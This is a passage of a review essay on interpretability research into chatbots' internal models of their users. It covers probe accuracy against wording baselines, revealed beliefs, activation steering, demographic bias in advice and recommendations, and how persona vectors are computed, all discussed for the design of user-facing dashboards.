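A wording baseline that counts words predicts user attributes about as well as probes that read the activations of a 13-billion-parameter network. All four probe scores lie within the baseline's 95 percent confidence interval. The probe's largest lead is two points, for gender, or about ten of the 480 conversations that Chen and colleagues tested it on. The baseline leaves so little room for improvement that U is hardly worth calculating. It is 0.27 for gender and −0.24 for education, and Garg relies on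 the raw comparison instead.

The word counter also matched the age labels more often than GPT-4 did. This is unlikely to reflect a better understanding of people. The word counter was trained on thousands of labelled examples of how the generating models write a "child" or an "older adult", which GPT-4 did not have. Garg's tests across the two generators support this explanation. The word counter's accuracy drops on conversations from a model it was not trained on, and Garg concludes that part of the cue is the generating model's style.

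That holds for age and socioeconomic status, but not obviously for gender. The gender baseline reaches only 0.77 even when it is trained and tested on LLaMa2Chat's conversations, so most of the drop to 0.76 must come from those conversations being harder. They would be a good place to look for a user model, since the baseline leaves headroom of 0.23 on them instead of 0.08. A probe score of 0.94 on those conversations alone would be much harder to explain by wording.

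### Claims that pass the same test

Garg re-examined three other well-known claims, and each holds at least in part, so the wording baseline does not overturn every probing result.

In the Othello experiment, a baseline that uses which player placed each disc but ignores later flips is right for 80 percent of squares. Linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" score 74 percent, which is below the baseline, so they show nothing beyond the placement of the discs. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reaches 99 percent, closing 92 percent of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy. The network must therefore represent the effect of the flips.

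Gurnee and Tegmark reported that Llama-2 represents where places are. The spelling of a place's name accounts for 61 percent of the variation in coordinates for places around the world and 46 percent for places in the United States. The probes recover between 63 and 77 percent of the remaining variation. For places within New York City, spelling accounts for 33 percent, helped by borough names and street numbers. The probes account for 22 percent with a small Llama-2 model and 36 percent with a large one, so their scores can't show that the model represents where places are within the city.

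The third claim, by Marks and Tegmark, is that models represent whether a statement is true. Probes trained on statements comparing two numbers were 97 percent accurate on statements about Spanish translations, while a word-counting classifier with the same training did no better than chance. On the number comparisons, though, wording alone was enough for 97 to 99 percent accuracy.

In the findings that hold up, the words of the input don't reveal the answer. The role-played conversations don't meet this condition, because the instruction was to make the user's attribute show.

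Garg concludes only that the published accuracies don't establish whether the chatbot has a user model. A chatbot learns about a new user only from her words, so a perfect user model would also have scored about 0.98 on these conversations. To find out, researchers need conversations whose wording does not give the attribute away. The comparison between owning a Rolls-Royce and having a friend of a friend who owns one was a small step toward this.

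When the wording of a text doesn't match the facts about a user, activations can reflect the wording. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) examined written profiles of readers. In a map of the model's activations, the profiles fell into groups that looked like types of reader, but the groups reflected the language of the profiles rather than the readers' tastes. A probe predicting which genre each of 1,500 users had mostly reviewed was right 45 percent of the time, while always answering "romance" would have been right 53 percent of the time.

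Beating the wording baseline also wouldn't prove that the chatbot uses what the probe reads. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), probes on a small Llama model could tell with up to 72% accuracy whether the name at the end of a message was a man's or a woman's, but the name had no effect on the answers. The style of the message, which the study associates with gender, did affect them. A gauge driven by the name would have shown users a reading that had no effect on the answers they got.

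### Stated identity against stereotype

Another problem with the role-played conversations is that GPT-3.5 mostly conveyed that a user was male through things it associates with men. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, object that this makes it impossible to isolate the effect of stereotypes. They built 14,000 conversations from templates so that they could control stated identity and stereotypes separately. A simulated user either states an identity at the start ("Hello I am a 16-year-old") or doesn't, and then asks for advice in six further rounds about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits that are either neutral or stereotypical of some group.

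The probes were trained only on the opening messages, with an extra category for users who had stated nothing. They reached 100 percent accuracy on these messages, as expected, since the answer is in the text. After six neutral rounds, a more informative test, the probes still identified the stated group more than 90 percent of the time in Llama 3.1 8B, but accuracy for age fell to 67 percent in OLMo 2 7B.

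The probe's reading of the user's age probably drifted more than OLMo's own estimate did. Neplenbroek and colleagues also measured the probability each model gave each age group as the next word after the appended sentence. The stated group was still the most likely one in about 90 percent of conversations, in OLMo as in the other two models. A dashboard based on the probe would therefore have overstated how much the chatbot's estimate had changed.

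When the user stated no identity, all three models inferred one from stereotypical topics, especially for gender and race. For several groups, this happened even when the user had stated a different identity at the start. In one example, a user says he is male and then talks about clothing design, and Gemma 2 9B begins to treat him as a woman. A dashboard should catch this kind of mistake. The example also shows why a probe needs training data in which gender and clothing design do not always go together.

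An informal experiment on Llama-3.2-3B tested whether a probe's estimate of the user's age changes when someone new takes over the chat, such as the mother of a child who has been chatting about dinosaurs. The estimate usually changed at once if the newcomer announced herself, and within about two turns if she did not. When the experimenter asked the model for the user's age group, it answered "child" most of the time, whoever was writing. However, the probe was trained on the role-played conversations that Garg re-analysed, and a probe that detected only childish or adult wording would also react quickly. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how fast a gauge would move than of how fast the model's own estimate changes.

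*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly such probes can transfer. The researchers placed a sentence revealing some attribute of the user before ordinary requests and trained probes on the resulting activations of three models. On more examples of the same kind, the probes scored between 0.98 and 0.99 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. On conversations without planted cues, they scored between 0.39 and 0.43. Probes trained on conversations like these scored between 0.70 and 0.72 on them.

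The second test removed the planted cues, but it also changed what the probes had to predict, from a label chosen by the experimenters to the model's own answers to multiple-choice questions about the user. Its conversations were not all natural either, since Holmov and colleagues mixed about 27,000 real ones with about 31,000 adversarial prompts to get more variety. Still, the drop from 0.98 to about 0.40 is a strong reason not to show real users the readings of a probe trained on planted cues.

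### Beliefs that show in the answers

Chen and colleagues trained their probes to predict the role in the instruction. When the chatbot misjudges a user, a probe that is perfect by this standard would therefore show the correct attribute and hide the mistake. Using the model's own view as the target solves this problem, which the wording baseline does not address.

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, a study from the non-profit Transluce, base their method on this distinction. Suppose a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the dollar. If the chatbot gives the rate for the euro, it has assumed that she lives in France or nearby. They call an assumption about the user that is evident from a chatbot's answers a revealed belief, whether or not it is true.

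To measure which value of a user attribute the chatbot assumes, the researchers extend a conversation with follow-up questions whose good answers depend on that attribute, such as where to renew a driving licence. The chatbot answers several times. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, then judges which value each answer assumed, or "none of the above", and the researchers average the judgements.

A readout of the user model then has to pass two tests, consistency and control. It passes the first if it matches the revealed belief. It passes the second if, when researchers change the activations to switch the readout from "female" to "male", the chatbot's answers switch too.

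Choi and colleagues train a decoder instead of a separate probe for each attribute. The decoder is a copy of the chat model that learns to answer questions about activations. Its input is a row of question marks followed by a question such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?" The activations from the original conversation replace those of the question marks. Because the decoder is a language model, it can in principle answer questions about attributes that weren't covered in its training, which a probe cannot do.

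The training examples cover 80 user attributes. In each example, a hidden instruction tells the chatbot something about the user, such as that she exercises a few times a month, and the user asks a question for which this matters, such as how many calories to eat. The team kept only examples in which the answer reflected the attribute, and did so more than without the instruction. They needed the second condition because models have defaults. For example, models tend to answer questions that depend on the user's country as if the user were in the United States. For Llama 3.1 8B, the team kept about 79,000 of 399,000 examples. In the rest, the chatbot had the information but did not visibly use it, or the example was poor. Labelling those examples with the stated attribute would have trained the decoder to output attributes that the chatbot's answers did not reflect.

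### Results on real conversations

The hardest test used PRISM, a collection of conversations between real people and chatbots in which participants also filled in a survey about themselves. Even measuring the revealed belief was difficult, because many follow-up questions biased the answer. For example, when the team asked Llama to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always a woman. The team found only two requests that worked, one for a Wikipedia-style information box and one for an obituary, and they worked only for gender in the 8-billion-parameter model. The team kept the conversations in which both requests led to the same gender, whether or not it was correct.

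On PRISM, the decoder matched the participant's true gender 61 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent when the team asked the chatbot directly. It matched the chatbot's revealed belief more often, 73 percent of the time. This gap is the most useful result for a dashboard because it suggests that the decoder's output reflects what the chatbot assumes about the user and not just what the user is like. The decoder also predicted the revealed belief better than a linear probe trained on participants' true genders. That comparison somewhat favours the decoder because it read the user's whole last message, while the probe read only five tokens at the start of the chatbot's turn.

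The 73 percent figure needs its own baseline. If Llama assumed one gender in most of these conversations, a decoder could score well by always guessing that gender. A word counter trained on revealed beliefs might also score well, for the same reasons that apply to Chen and colleagues' probes. Even at face value, the figure means the display would misreport Llama's assumption about gender, the only attribute the team could measure, in more than a quarter of conversations.

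Asking the chatbot directly for the user's gender worked less well with the larger model. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the decoder matched the true gender 47 percent of the time, while direct questions did so 26 percent of the time in free form and 6 percent with multiple choice. Choi and colleagues suggest that direct questions may become less reliable as models become more capable, but two models and one sensitive attribute are thin evidence for a trend. Developers may well also train chatbots not to guess a user's gender aloud.

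Choi and colleagues compared a decoder that reads a single middle layer with one that reads all layers. Neither was clearly better at reading, but the control test showed a difference. The researchers adjusted the activations in 20 small steps until the decoder gave a new answer, such as Lebanon instead of Switzerland, and then let the chatbot continue. The chatbot's answers generally changed to match when they used the all-layer decoder, but changed little when they used the single-layer one, even though that decoder's own answer had changed. The adjustments had presumably altered features that affect the single-layer decoder but that the chatbot hardly uses. Similarly, a decoder trained on more general data read users' self-descriptions almost perfectly but was worse for steering the chatbot.

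The single-layer decoder can still be useful as a gauge. In another experiment, the team traced which neurons led the chatbot to conclude that a user was from France, India or South Korea, and amplified them. As the chatbot became more likely to name the country, both decoders' answers shifted in the same direction, although neither had been trained on such interventions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the same information-box task to look for neurons of this kind, for example those that lead the model to list a user who enjoys lifting heavy weights as male. So a decoder can register a real change in the user model even if it is a poor tool for making one. Designers of a dashboard that offers both a reading and a slider have to test each separately.

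Other researchers have begun to compare internal signals with behaviour instead of labels. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) reports a signal whose strength correlates with changes in recommendations, with coefficients of up to 0.87.

### How much a real conversation gives away

Most people don't reveal who they are in every line the way role-played users do. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models can infer users' demographics from about 8,000 PRISM conversations and 26,500 from the Community Alignment Dataset.

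They gave Kimi K2.6, a more powerful model than the ones they probed, the PRISM conversations and asked it to fill in seven attributes. It was more accurate than always choosing the most common answer on only two of them: gender (59 percent against 50) and English proficiency (70 against 59). It was less accurate on age (51 against 53) and education (33 against 60). It chose "male", "18–34 years old" and "native speaker" too often. They switched off the model's reasoning mode to save computation, so these figures may understate what it can do.

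In nearly every case, probes on Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B beat the baselines in some later layers, but their scores were low. The best reached an F1 of about 0.40 with all categories and about 0.70 when separating only two equally common groups, where guessing gives 0.50. Scores on role-played users were 0.94 to 0.98.

If always guessing the most common gender is right about half the time in PRISM, then Transluce's 61 percent accuracy is a modest gain, and the 47 percent for the larger Llama model is no gain. The comparison is inexact because Transluce used a different selection of the conversations.

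Despite the low scores, the chatbot may still have a user model, but a wrong one, so Neplenbroek and colleagues also looked at its behaviour. They appended questions about salaries, benefits, medical care, law and politics to the conversations and compared the answers between groups. Where the recommended salaries differed significantly, the gap between the furthest-apart groups averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. Salary recommendations could differ by as much as $20,000 between individual conversations.

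Most of that variation was associated with the topics users had discussed. Earlier talk of luxury travel led to higher salary recommendations, and talk of budgets or job hunting led to lower ones. Gemma's recommendations differed by an average of $1,508 between two users from different groups who had discussed the same topic, and by $1,677 between two users from the same group who had discussed different topics.

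Younger people talk about job hunting more often. If the chatbot recommends slightly lower salaries to users who mention it, younger people can get lower figures on average without the chatbot representing anyone's age. A dashboard showing "age: unknown" would then be accurate but would miss the reason for the lower figure, which "You mentioned looking for a job" would come closer to explaining.

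The participants were paid to chat, and the study looked at one conversation at a time. People who use a chatbot every day for months presumably reveal much more, and stronger models may infer more from the same text. But a dashboard often has to show something after three or four messages, when the evidence for a detailed demographic picture is weakest.

### What a percentage on the display can mean

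Chen and colleagues' dashboard shows the leading category for each attribute with a percentage. They describe the percentage as the chatbot's confidence, but it comes from a probe. For example, the dashboard might show "child: 75 percent" for the teacher who writes in her pupils' slang.

She will probably take this as the chance that she is a child. That is right only if the probe's percentages match actual frequencies, which high accuracy does not guarantee, and the service's mix of users resembles the mix in the training data. About a quarter of the role-played users in the age data were children, which gives starting odds of 1 to 3. A reading of 75 percent, or odds of 3 to 1, therefore means that a child is nine times as likely as someone older to produce such a conversation. If only 2 percent of a service's users are children, the odds are 9 × 2/98, or about 0.18, which is a chance of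 about 16 percent. The display should then show 16 percent instead of 75 for the same conversation, even if the probe works perfectly.

The percentages for different categories don't have to add up to 100. Each category has its own probe, which only separates that category from the rest, so a display could show "child: 75 percent" and "adolescent: 60 percent" at once. For gender, Chen and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the system can register strong signs of both or of neither. A user who sees only the top category won't know which category came second.

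The 75 percent figure means only that the activations resemble those from conversations that GPT-3.5 or LLaMa2Chat wrote when told to play a child. Given Garg's analysis, that resemblance could be in wording alone.

Reporting a revealed belief would let the display show a number that is easier to understand. If the software asked ten hidden follow-up questions and seven of the answers suited a child, the display could say that the chatbot treats the user as a child in seven answers out of ten. The teacher could understand that without knowing what a probe is, and she could check it by asking such questions herself. The chatbot would have to generate ten extra answers each time, and the choice of questions would affect the result, as the stories with female heroes showed. A decoder could predict the number from the activations with much less computation, but for now the best evidence that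 its prediction would be right is 73 percent agreement on one attribute in one small model.

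## Intervention experiments: how the inferred user changes the answer

A gauge that correctly reads "low income" is of little use if the chatbot would give a rich user the same answer. To test whether a reading matters, researchers change the activations behind it and see what happens to the answer.

Chen and colleagues intervened on LLaMa2Chat-13B with their second set of probes, the control probes. They trained these on activations at the last token of the user's latest message, without the appended sentence about the user's age or gender. For each of the four attributes, they prepared 30 questions whose answers might depend on it. While the chatbot answered, they pushed its activations 8 units along the probe's direction in each of layers 20 to 29, the third quarter of the network. GPT-4 then judged whether the answer had changed in the intended way. The success rate was between 0.93 and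 1.00, depending on the attribute, or 28 to 30 of the 30 questions.

In one example, the researchers steered the chatbot's inference about the user's socioeconomic status, which changed whether it offered a direct flight to Hawaii. A user who gets only connecting flights still sees a polite, useful answer and has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. Participants who later tried the dashboard found similar biases themselves.

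The main objection to the probes' accuracy doesn't apply to these results. Garg found that wording alone predicts the attributes at least as well as the control probes do, but a word counter can't change what a chatbot writes. The direction evidently influences the answer, but it is less certain what the direction represents. A direction for "the user is a child" and one for "write for a child" would both make the answer simpler. If a mother asked for a bedtime story to read to her daughter, only the second would apply, and a gauge based on it would indicate that the chatbot had classified the mother as a child.

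### Why the better reader steers worse

Chen and colleagues also tried steering with the reading probes, which they had trained on the appended sentence. This worked on 24 to 28 of the 30 questions (0.80 to 0.93). Yet the reading probes are the more accurate ones, by a small margin on the role-played conversations and a much larger one on comments by real Reddit users (0.85 against 0.70).

The reading probe is trained on activations from when the chatbot is about to name the user's age. Steering applies the same direction at other times, such as when the chatbot is in the middle of a sentence about savings accounts. Chen and colleagues argue that the reading probe therefore pushes activations out of distribution, towards values that the network doesn't normally produce while it answers. The control probe is trained on activations from just before the answer begins, so its direction fits the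 activations there better.

There is also a more general reason: a probe's weights are chosen to cancel out distractions, so they needn't match how activations change when the user changes. Suppose the first number in an activation equals the user's youth plus the informality of her message, and the second equals the informality alone. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, so θ = (1, −1), and it reads youth perfectly. Steering along θ raises the first number and lowers the second by the same amount. But young users who write just as formally as older ones differ from them only in the first number. Steering has therefore lowered informality as well, and the chatbot may answer its newly young user in a stiffer style.

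Transluce's single-layer decoder also read about as well as its all-layer decoder but steered much worse. If a dashboard used the best tool for reading and the best tool for steering, its gauge and slider would therefore follow different directions. A user could move the slider to "adult", get an adult's answer and still see a gauge that shows "child".

### From the user's words to the answer

For the user model to affect the answer, the user's words have to change the activations, and the activations have to change the answer. Steering tests only the second step. Causal mediation analysis can measure how much of the words' effect on the answer passes through the user model.

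In *What Kind of User Are You?*, a 2025 workshop paper, Chen, Wu and colleagues used probes and steering on several open-weight chatbots. They first measured how the user's attributes affected the probes' readings, and deleted single words from the user's message to see how much each one changed the reading. Then they steered the chatbots' answers to 120 requests, which had the same effect as telling the chatbot outright who the user was. As they increased the represented socioeconomic status step by step, the prices of the items the chatbot suggested rose too.

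The match with plainly stated attributes is the most useful of these findings because it ties the direction to information about the user that anyone can read in the prompt. But the experiment shows how the chatbot responds to real users only if the experimenters change the activations in much the same way as a user's words do. If mentioning a grandson moves the activations by one unit and the experimenters move them by eight, the experiment shows how the chatbot could answer when the signal about the user is much stronger than a conversation would produce.

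Activation patching avoids this problem because the transplanted activation comes from a real run of the model. Yan and colleagues used it to find the layers that matter. They patched the last token's activation from a conversation with cues to the user's identity into a neutral version of it, and compared the predictions for the first token of the answer. The score for a layer is

share recovered = 1 − D(patched, cued) / D(neutral, cued)

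where D measures how far apart two sets of predicted probabilities are. If the neutral and cued predictions are 0.20 apart and patching reduces the distance to 0.05, the layer's activation has carried over 75 percent of the cues' effect. No push of arbitrary size is involved.

### Cues that users never meant to give

Users seldom tell a chatbot their class or race, so much of the concern is about implicit personalisation, where a chatbot's answers change in response to indirect cues about the user's identity.

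Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, tested whether models infer users' demographics from their names and jobs. They trained probes on four open models with 2,500 invented messages in which users stated their gender, race and class. Each message also mentioned someone with different attributes ("my neighbor is rich"), so that a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting the word "rich". They then applied the probes to messages that gave only a name or an occupation.

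In Magistral, a French model with 24 billion parameters, the probe for gender separated common male first names from common female ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.989, where guessing gives 0.5. Jobs with a larger share of women in US labour statistics tended to get more female readings, with rank correlations between 0.79 and 0.87 in the three larger models. Readings of class followed hourly wages in the same statistics less closely, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.70.

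The wording baseline can't explain this result, because a word counter trained on the same messages would have had no basis for connecting "plumber" with men. The result could still come from the word "plumber" rather than from a model of the user. The occupation messages were all in the first person, and adding messages in which the user's brother is the plumber would have been a good check.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also steered along the probes' directions and asked the models to guess whether the user had parents from France or Nigeria, was named Luna or Max, and lived in the South Bronx or Manhattan. The guesses shifted with the strength of the steering. This shows that the directions affect a model's answers when it is asked to guess who the user is, but not that they affect career advice.

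They ran a separate test on career advice that examined only answers, so they could include OpenAI's GPT-5, whose activations outsiders can't record. The model had to choose a job for the user from each of 200 pairs, with one job stereotypically male and the other stereotypically female. When the user stated a gender ("as a man"), GPT-5 refused over 98 percent of the time and asked for more context. When the hidden instructions listed a sport among its memories of the user, it answered, choosing the stereotypically male job 82.7 percent of the time for sports associated with men and 62.5 percent of the time for sports associated with women.

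So a chatbot that refuses to give gendered advice can still give advice that differs along gendered lines. This test can't show whether GPT-5 inferred a gender from the sport, because a chatbot might recommend different jobs to a boxer and a dancer based on what the sports involve. The 20-point gap is good evidence of implicit personalisation in a leading commercial model of 2025, but it doesn't indicate what a probe would have read inside the model.

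### A signal that tracks the change

Yan and colleagues measured activations and answers in the same conversations, which neither half of the previous study did. GPT-4o wrote 50 sets of conversations. Across the conversations in a set, each chatbot turn kept the same topic, while the user's five messages contained either cues to an identity, such as a food or a holiday, or neutral filler. The cues covered nine identities: three for race, two for gender and four for age. Every conversation ended with a request for five films.

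To measure how much the answer changed, the researchers calculated the distance in meaning between plot summaries of the films recommended with and without cues. They also calculated the share of films that GPT-4o associated with the identity in question. A human annotator agreed with GPT-4o's labels for 93 percent of films on race but only 63 percent on age, mostly because their labels differed on which films are "adult".

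Cues that the user was Black, or that the user was a child, changed the recommendations significantly in all five models. Cues that the user was White did so in none, presumably because the models' default recommendations already suit that audience. Yan and colleagues also measured the difference between the cued and neutral activations at the layers identified by patching. The larger this difference was in a conversation, the more the recommended films changed. The correlation reached 0.87 for Asian cues in Llama-3-8B. For Black cues, it ranged from 0.49 to 0.82 across models when measured by plot summaries. For White cues, it never exceeded 0.34, as the recommendations changed little.

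A dashboard needs a quantity inside the model that rises with personalisation, and this is about the closest anyone has come to one. But computing it requires a neutral version of the same conversation, which doesn't exist for a real user. It is also only a magnitude, so a dashboard could use it to warn that "your identity may be affecting this answer" but not to tell the user which identity.

Even that label might go too far, because a mention of Kwanzaa is a topic as well as a cue to race. A model may recommend films about Black families because the conversation is about Kwanzaa. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of the topic from the effect of the cue, and they don't claim that the model infers a user's identity before it recommends a film.

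### Different cues for the same group

If a chatbot inferred that a user was Black and then adapted its advice accordingly, it shouldn't matter much how it found out. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, using 14.8 million prompts to two open models and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The prompts were requests for health, salary and legal advice that shouldn't depend on race or gender. The cue to the user's demographic group was a first name, a dialect, an earlier conversation with a real member of that group, or an explicit label such as "User is a Black male".

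For each prompt, the team calculated how much adding a cue changed the answer, then compared these changes across cues. Two different lists of typically Black names changed the answers in almost the same way, with a correlation of about 0.99. Across different types of cue for the same racial group, the correlation averaged only 0.66. Dialect correlated least with the other types, at about 0.49. Black and White versions of the same type of cue produced nearly identical changes, with a correlation of 0.98.

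Part of that last figure probably reflects the format of the cues. Adding a line with the user's name, or a long earlier conversation, can change an answer regardless of the group it suggests, and the prompt without a cue contains neither. Still, the low agreement between cue types is hard to explain if a single internal variable for race determines the advice. The direction of bias also varied between cues. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, some cues led to more favourable answers for Black users and others to less favourable ones.

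A slider for race or gender moves activations along one direction, so it shows users one version of how the chatbot treats a group. That version most likely reflects the cues the designers used to train the probe. If they trained it on stated identities, the slider may well miss how the chatbot responds to someone who writes in African American English.

### Deleting the signal, or asking the chatbot to ignore it

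Some users would rather have no personalisation than corrected personalisation. They can ask the chatbot to ignore their demographics in one sentence, without access to its activations. In their study of real conversations, Neplenbroek and colleagues told the models not to base advice on any characteristic of the user, but this helped only with political questions.

Yan and colleagues compared such an instruction with deleting the signal from the activations. For each attribute they averaged the differences between cued and neutral activations to get a direction v of length one, and changed the activation h to

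h′ = h − α(v·h)v

Setting α = 1 removes the part of h that lies along v, while α = 5 subtracts five times that part, which reverses its direction and makes it four times as large.

The intervention, at the best strength for each case, matched or beat the instruction in 16 of 18 cases when measured by plot summaries. On Qwen3-8B it was up to 9.2 times as effective. The results were less favorable when measured by the share of films that fit a stereotype. The table shows the change in that share, in percentage points, for some of the cases, so negative numbers mean fewer such films.

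| Model | Attribute removed (other cue present) | Exact deletion (α = 1) | Best strength | Instruction to ignore demographics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Gender (race) | −0.9 | −16.9 (α = 5) | +2.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Race (age) | −5.9 | −13.0 (α = 4) | −4.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Race (gender) | −1.9 | −9.2 (α = 5) | −4.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | Race (gender) | −1.7 | −3.0 (α = 2) | +2.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | Gender (race) | +2.7 | +1.4 (α = 0.5) | −7.6 |
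| Llama-3-8B | Age (race) | +2.6 | +1.8 (α = 0.5) | −7.3 |

The big reductions come from pushing the component along the direction well past zero. Setting it exactly to zero was about as good as the instruction for race in one Qwen3-8B setting and worse in the other. For gender and age in Llama-3-8B, only the instruction worked. The instruction backfired elsewhere, for instance on gender in Mistral, where it slightly increased the share of stereotyped films. Random directions of matched strength did not reduce race-associated films in Qwen3-8B, so the effect there is specific to the direction.

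This evidence covers film recommendations in three fairly small models, which is too little to make either method the default. A designer would have to test both on the chatbot in question. Accuracy on MMLU, a standard test of school and college subjects, fell by at most 2.8 points, so the interventions did little damage to general knowledge.

A switch that removes age would need particular care. It is good that the chatbot recommends children's films when a child asks for something to watch, and Yan and colleagues warn that suppressing the age signal could remove this protection along with the stereotypes.

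### Sliders for attributes that belong together

Chen and colleagues' steering method treats attributes as independent, so a user can change the chatbot's representation of her age without changing its representation of her education. In real people, age and education are correlated. The training data contains hardly any ten-year-olds with degrees, and nobody knows how the chatbot will answer a user it represents as one.

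Moving the slider for one attribute can also change the reading for another. If the directions for age and education have length one and the cosine of the angle between them is c, then a push of N units along the age direction changes the education score by N × c. With N = 8 and c = 0.25, the education score rises by 2. For a probe with the form introduced earlier, that raises an education reading of 50 percent to 88 percent.

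Yan and colleagues made the directions perpendicular by subtracting the overlap before they removed anything, but this did not reliably keep the attributes separate. Of 18 attempts to remove one attribute's influence while another cue was present, seven significantly reduced the films associated with the target, and only three of those seven left the other attribute's films as they were. The cleanest case was in Mistral, where removing gender left race-associated films almost unchanged. In Qwen3-8B, removing race reduced race-associated films by 13 points and age-associated films by 10. Later layers can mix the attributes again after their directions have been made perpendicular.

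The effects of attributes on answers might also combine in a complicated way. When Yan and colleagues put two kinds of cue into one conversation, their effects on the activations looked roughly additive. A weighted combination of the differences each cue produced alone reconstructed the combined difference much better than either difference did by itself. But in the three models for which they did this calculation, the films changed by 28 to 38 percent less than the sum of the two separate changes.

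That shortfall may exaggerate the interaction. The distance between plot summaries can't fall below zero, and it includes drift that has nothing to do with identity. Suppose any change of wording adds 0.1 to the distance and each cue adds another 0.1. Each single-cue conversation then shows a change of 0.2, so the predicted sum is 0.4. The combined conversation shows 0.3, a shortfall of 25 percent, even though the cues don't interact. When the researchers instead used the share of stereotyped films for the first attribute and subtracted the share in the neutral answers, none of 90 comparisons differed significantly from simple addition.

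Clear interactions were rare, appearing in 12 of the 405 contrasts that Yan and colleagues tested. In Llama-3-8B, for example, switching from White to Black cues raised the share of race-associated films by 26 points when the other cues were female but by only 10 when they were male.

*LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026), a much larger audit, supports the same conclusion. The researchers had 13 open models answer questionnaire items about 10,000 invented Indian people who differed in gender identity, age, sexual orientation, class, caste and religion. They predicted each answer by adding the separate effects of the six attributes, then looked for pairs of attributes for which the sum was wrong. On average, it was wrong for 3.0 percent of the 738 pairs they tested. The combination of gender identity and sexual orientation deviated most from the sum in every model.

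They also show why other audits find more interactions. If being a woman adds 3 points of anxiety to a model's picture of someone and being Muslim adds 4 points of depression, a Muslim woman ends up √(3² + 4²) = 5 points from the starting position. Many audits would count this as an interaction because it is further than either attribute takes her alone, even though the two effects just add together.

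These models were describing fictional people, whereas a chatbot with a slider is talking to a user. Even so, the two studies suggest that separate sliders are a tolerable approximation for most pairs of attributes, and that designers should look for the exceptions before release. The spillover in Qwen3-8B is the more pressing problem, because a user who sets one slider can't tell that she has also changed something else.

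### What steering cannot show about ordinary use

If pushing a chatbot's activations along a direction changes its answer, the chatbot can respond to that direction. Whether it does so in normal use depends on how far real conversations move the activations along that direction and how the later layers process the change.

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) provides the starkest example, although it concerns loan applicants rather than people chatting. Tripathy and Buckmann gave Google's Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The model approved 27.27 percent of those with typically White names and 27.13 percent of those with typically Black names. But the average difference between the two groups' activations grew from layer to layer until just before the end of the network.

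They then added this average difference, multiplied by up to 40, to the activations for 32 approved applications with White names. In layers 18 to 24, the largest multiple turned almost all the approvals into rejections. Subtracting the difference from the activations for applications with Black names changed few decisions. In Qwen2.5-14B, by contrast, the interventions mainly changed decisions on applications with Black names.

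Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that auditing outputs is not enough, because a model that treats people equally may still contain associations that someone could exploit. That is a reasonable worry for a bank's security team, but an applicant can learn little from it about her own case. At two layers that the researchers examined, the average difference between the groups was about 1 percent of the size of an activation. Multiplying that difference by 40 raises it to about 40 percent, which is far more than any change of name produces.

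On a dashboard, a race gauge for this model could show a strong signal that had no effect on the decision. A race slider would be more misleading, because its upper end would produce discrimination that the model doesn't otherwise show, and users would naturally take this as how the model treats Black applicants. Chen and colleagues' interventions could have the same problem. They push by 8 units in each of ten successive layers, and because each layer adds to what the one below passes on, the pushes can add up to as much as 80 units if their directions line up.

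Effects in ordinary conversations, such as the small salary gaps that Neplenbroek and colleagues found, are much weaker than those from steering. Designers could bring sliders closer to ordinary use by making one notch equal to the average difference between the model's activations in real conversations with the two groups. If a user moved the slider by one notch and her flight to Hawaii gained a stopover, she would learn how an everyday misjudgement of her income could change the chatbot's answer.

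## Experiments on a chatbot's model of itself

Viégas and Wattenberg deliberately define the system model loosely. It covers any feature related to the system's overall behaviour, including what the system intends to communicate and variables that work somewhat like emotions. Under this definition, a reading that rises whenever a chatbot writes flattery is part of the system model, even if the network represents nothing about itself.

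A dashboard can be useful even if the chatbot has no model of itself, just as an oven's thermometer is useful although the oven has no model of its own temperature. But a reading means something different if it comes from a self-model. For example, if a user asks for a speech by a fawning courtier, a gauge that responds to flattering text will go up, although the chatbot is not flattering the user. One way to test what a gauge responds to is to attribute the same words or feelings to someone else and see whether the reading changes.

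### How to compute a persona vector

Researchers at Anthropic introduced persona vectors in 2025. These are directions in activation space associated with character traits such as sycophancy. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, computed them for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, to build an interface for ordinary users. For each trait, the procedure has five steps:

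1. Another model, Claude Haiku 3.5, writes five pairs of instructions. For empathy, one instruction in a pair asks for compassion and the other for detachment.
2. The same model writes 40 situations that give the trait a chance to show, such as a close friend losing a job.
3. Llama responds to each situation under each of the ten instructions. This gives 400 replies, and the software records the activations for all of them.
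4. GPT-4.1-mini rates how strongly each reply expresses the trait, from 0 to 100. The researchers keep replies written for the trait only if they score above 50, and replies written against it only if they score below 50.
5. They average the activations over the tokens of each reply, then over the replies in each group, and subtract one average from the other.

The persona vector is therefore

v = h̄₊ − h̄₋

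where h̄₊ is the average activation for replies that express the trait and h̄₋ the average for replies that don't. To read the trait from a new activation a, the software computes the dot product a·v. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) does this with the average activation over a whole reply. Karny and colleagues use the last token of the instructions that define a chatbot's character, so their score is a forecast made before the chatbot has written anything.

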